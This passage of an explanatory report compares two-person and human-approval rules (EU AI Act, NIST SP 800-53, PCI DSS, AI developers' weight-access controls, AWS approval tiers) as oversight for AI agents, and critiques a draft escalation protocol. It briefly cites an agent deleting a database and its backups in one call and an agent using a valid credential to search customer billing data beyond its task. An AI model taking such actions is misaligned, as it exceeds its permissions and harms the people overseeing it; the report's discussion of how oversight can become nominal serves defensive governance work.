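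Under its draft guidelines, the Commission would count high-risk uses as part of an agent's purpose if the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising promotes the same uses. The shop could also take on a provider's duties by setting its maintenance agent to screen job applicants. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

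Adding an approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that oversight alone doesn't change a system's purpose, but that human involvement can help show that the system qualifies for an exemption, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

An agent that maintains databases for a power company is harder to classify, because Annex III includes safety components in the electricity supply. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's 2026 amendment to the Act, a system used solely for purposes like efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A privileged credential could change the classification because it affects how much damage a failure can do.

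### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) contains a two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An organisation may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

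The rule covers more than surveillance cameras. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of software that searches media archives for the faces or voices of public figures. But the rule doesn't apply when O unlocks the approval app with a fingerprint, because the relevant entry, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

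EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This can remove the second check where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

Recital 73 of the Act allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. The shop's quorum is stricter because it excludes the requester. Under the recital, it could be enough for the system to log the two separate verifications automatically.

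None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems under product law. The Act will cover most systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

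### Dual authorisation and separation of duties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. US federal agencies must choose controls from it, and many companies use it voluntarily or because a contract requires it.

Control AC-3(2), dual authorisation, is similar to the shop's quorum. The organisation lists privileged commands or other actions that the system must not execute without approval from two authorised individuals. NIST presents this as protection against insiders and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when safety depends on an immediate response.

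NIST's standard baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all leave out AC-3(2), so an agency has to decide for itself whether it needs dual authorisation, and for which commands. A related optional control, CP-9(7), requires two people to delete backups. It would have suited PocketOS, where one call deleted both the database and its backups.

AC-5, separation of duties, is in the moderate and high baselines. It requires the organisation to identify duties that different people should hold and to set access rights to match. For example, whoever administers access controls should not also administer the audit records. At the shop, D maintains the broker, so D should not be able to edit the broker's log. AC-5 differs from AC-3(2), which requires two people to agree to the same action, and an organisation can satisfy either without the other.

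NIST has started work on rules for agents. In August 2025 it proposed versions of the SP 800-53 controls for AI systems, including those with one or several agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. One of its questions is how to link an agent's identity to a person's when a human must authorise an action. The paper proposes a project and invites comments, so it imposes no duties.

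### Dual control of payment-card keys

Companies that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), mainly because their contracts with banks and card networks require it. Under requirement 3.7.6, companies must use split knowledge and dual control if staff manually handle cryptographic keys in readable form.

Split knowledge means that each person's part reveals nothing about the whole key. Suppose a 128-bit key K protects stored card numbers. The company could generate a random 128-bit number K₁, give it to one custodian and give the other

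K₂ = K ⊕ K₁,

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Combining K₁ and K₂ in the same way restores K, but either part alone is consistent with every possible key. Cutting the key in half would be much weaker, because a custodian who knew 64 bits would have only 2⁶⁴ possibilities left to try instead of 2¹²⁸.

Dual control means that at least two people must take part in using or managing the key, and neither can use the other's password or PIN. As with the password shares described earlier, the shop would still need a separate approval for each action. Requirement 3.7.6 also doesn't apply if a hardware module creates and stores the key so that staff never handle it in readable form.

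### Could a model be one of the two parties?

These rules describe the parties differently:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who the parties are | Could a model be one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Organisations using remote biometric identification, from December 2027 | At least two natural persons | No |
| SP 800-53, AC-3(2) | Organisations that select it | Two authorised individuals | No, on an ordinary reading |
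| SP 800-53, AC-5 | US agencies with moderate- or high-impact systems | Different individuals or roles | It could perform a separate duty |
| PCI DSS, dual control | Companies handling card data | Two or more separate entities, "usually persons" | Very unlikely |

The PCI glossary defines the parties to dual control as "usually" people, which leaves slight room for a model, but the standard's guidance on requirement 3.7.6 refers to people. Key custodians must also formally accept their responsibilities, and it is unclear what that would mean for a model.

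AC-5 is more flexible. The shop can separate two duties by having its agent propose a repair and O approve it. But if one engineer controlled both the agent and a reviewing model, the duties would be separated only in name. None of the four rules prevents the shop from adding a model's decision to the two human approvals.

### Two-party control of model weights

AI developers use two-party rules to protect their most valuable files, the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

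Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends that nobody at an AI company have permanent access to critical systems. Staff would instead ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections it introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. The more than 100 security controls include two-party authorisation for access to model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. This limit gives the company time to notice a theft even if both parties have approved the access.

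Two-party authorisation seems to be aimed at insiders, but under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the ASL-3 security standard didn't have to protect against anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The second approver may still stop such a person, but Anthropic didn't promise that its defences as a whole would. The announcement also gives no results, such as how often the second party refuses a request.

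OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a system in which several parties must approve access to storage that holds model weights, and access expires after a short time. A model suggests which role an employee should request, to avoid overly broad permissions, and people approve the request. The same division of work could be used for AI agents' credentials, since a poor suggestion from the model can't release a credential without human approval.

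These are the companies' own descriptions of rules for their employees, and the companies can change them. Common rules for agents are at an earlier stage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, and found that permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance among the field's security tasks. The report discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check it.

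### Approval tiers in AWS's guidance

Amazon Web Services offers more detailed advice on agents, though its customers don't have to follow it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by their impact and by how easily someone can reverse them:

- **Autonomous:** low-risk, reversible actions go ahead.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions go ahead, and an operator is told.
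- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person.

AWS recommends writing the tiers as Cedar policies at the gateway, so the agent can't skip them. An automatic filter removes requests that break a policy before they reach a reviewer.

AWS's security guidance on critical decisions is stricter about routine changes than the three-tier scheme. It lets agents read data without approval but calls for one reviewer even for low-risk writes. The shop's agent would therefore need approval to correct a typing error in a product description, which it could do alone under the three-tier scheme. The three tiers seem better for a change that staff can undo in seconds, because O's attention is limited. Both schemes would put the administrator password in the top tier, but neither requires two people to approve its use. AWS leaves the choice between one reviewer and several to the customer's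 risk policy.

Reviewers should receive the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely consequences and a history of what the agent has done so far. AWS advises saving the full context before notifying the reviewer and making the key facts easy to find. A reviewer who works by email can open it through a link that soon expires. The saved context also records what was available to the reviewer at the time, which helps if investigators later need to find out why the reviewer approved the action.

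For approval by someone other than the user, AWS describes a workflow that pauses and sends a token to an approval application. The application shows the request to the reviewer, then returns the token with a yes or no. If the time limit passes without an answer, the workflow escalates the request to a second reviewer or to management, or it falls back to a safe option, usually blocking the action. The reviewer never handles the workflow's credentials, but the workflow relies entirely on the application to report correctly that O said yes. For the administrator password, the shop should attach O's signature to the approval and have the broker check it.

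AWS also offers a simpler confirmation prompt, which suits applications where the user gives the approval. At the shop, the prompt would let the engineer approve his own agent's request.

### Does an approval protocol provide the oversight Article 14 requires?

Sato claims in the abstract of his draft that HEM, the escalation mechanism that holds an agent's session until a person decides, provides the technical specification for the oversight Article 14 requires.

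Article 14 allows providers to build oversight measures into a system and requires that people can override and stop the system. HEM lets them do both. It also addresses the quality of decisions. If an agent describes the consequences of an option in urgent or one-sided language, the controller must replace the description with a neutral one. HEM could therefore be a useful part of a high-risk system's oversight.

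But the draft doesn't support the broad claim. In a later section, Sato doesn't claim that systems following HEM satisfy any regulatory requirement. He also leaves the difference between genuine and nominal oversight to a future document, although the meaning of "effectively" in Article 14 depends on that difference.

Some of his legal references are also wrong. He cites Article 14(3)(d) for mandatory human review in certain fields and Article 14(3)(e) for human oversight measures, but paragraph 3 has only points (a) and (b). He also lists automatic logging under Article 14, but it is in Article 12 of the Act. A company that copied his table into its compliance documents, as he invites it to, would cite provisions that don't exist.

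A more practical problem is how HEM handles unanswered requests. After a timeout, one option is to approve the request automatically if a Cedar policy permits the action. Sato forbids this for high-value actions, but for other actions the agent can go ahead without anyone having looked at the request, even though the log would correctly show that HEM ran.

The same objection can apply when a person does answer. People often approve too readily, and a careless approval can leave the same record as a careful one. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports governance specialists' view that oversight depends on whether the overseer has enough AI literacy, training and authority. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people and support them. A protocol can check that O is on the list of approvers, but not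 that O understands databases or could refuse without displeasing a manager.

There is also no settled way to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as a challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. There is therefore no agreed threshold that HEM can be shown to meet or fail.

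AWS makes a milder version of Sato's claim, that logging reviewers' names and times creates a record that satisfies compliance requirements. That may be true of a rule that requires only records. Recital 73 also gives some support to relying on logs for biometric identification, but the two people must still have verified the match separately.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns that an agent can use a valid credential for something nobody intended. For example, an agent with permission to draft replies to customers might also search their purchase and billing histories. ISACA therefore wants companies to monitor what agents do and, in highly regulated settings, to test periodically whether the controls work in practice. An organisation that had to show effective oversight could keep its approval log together with its overseers' training records, their daily number of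 requests and the share of planted bad requests they refused.
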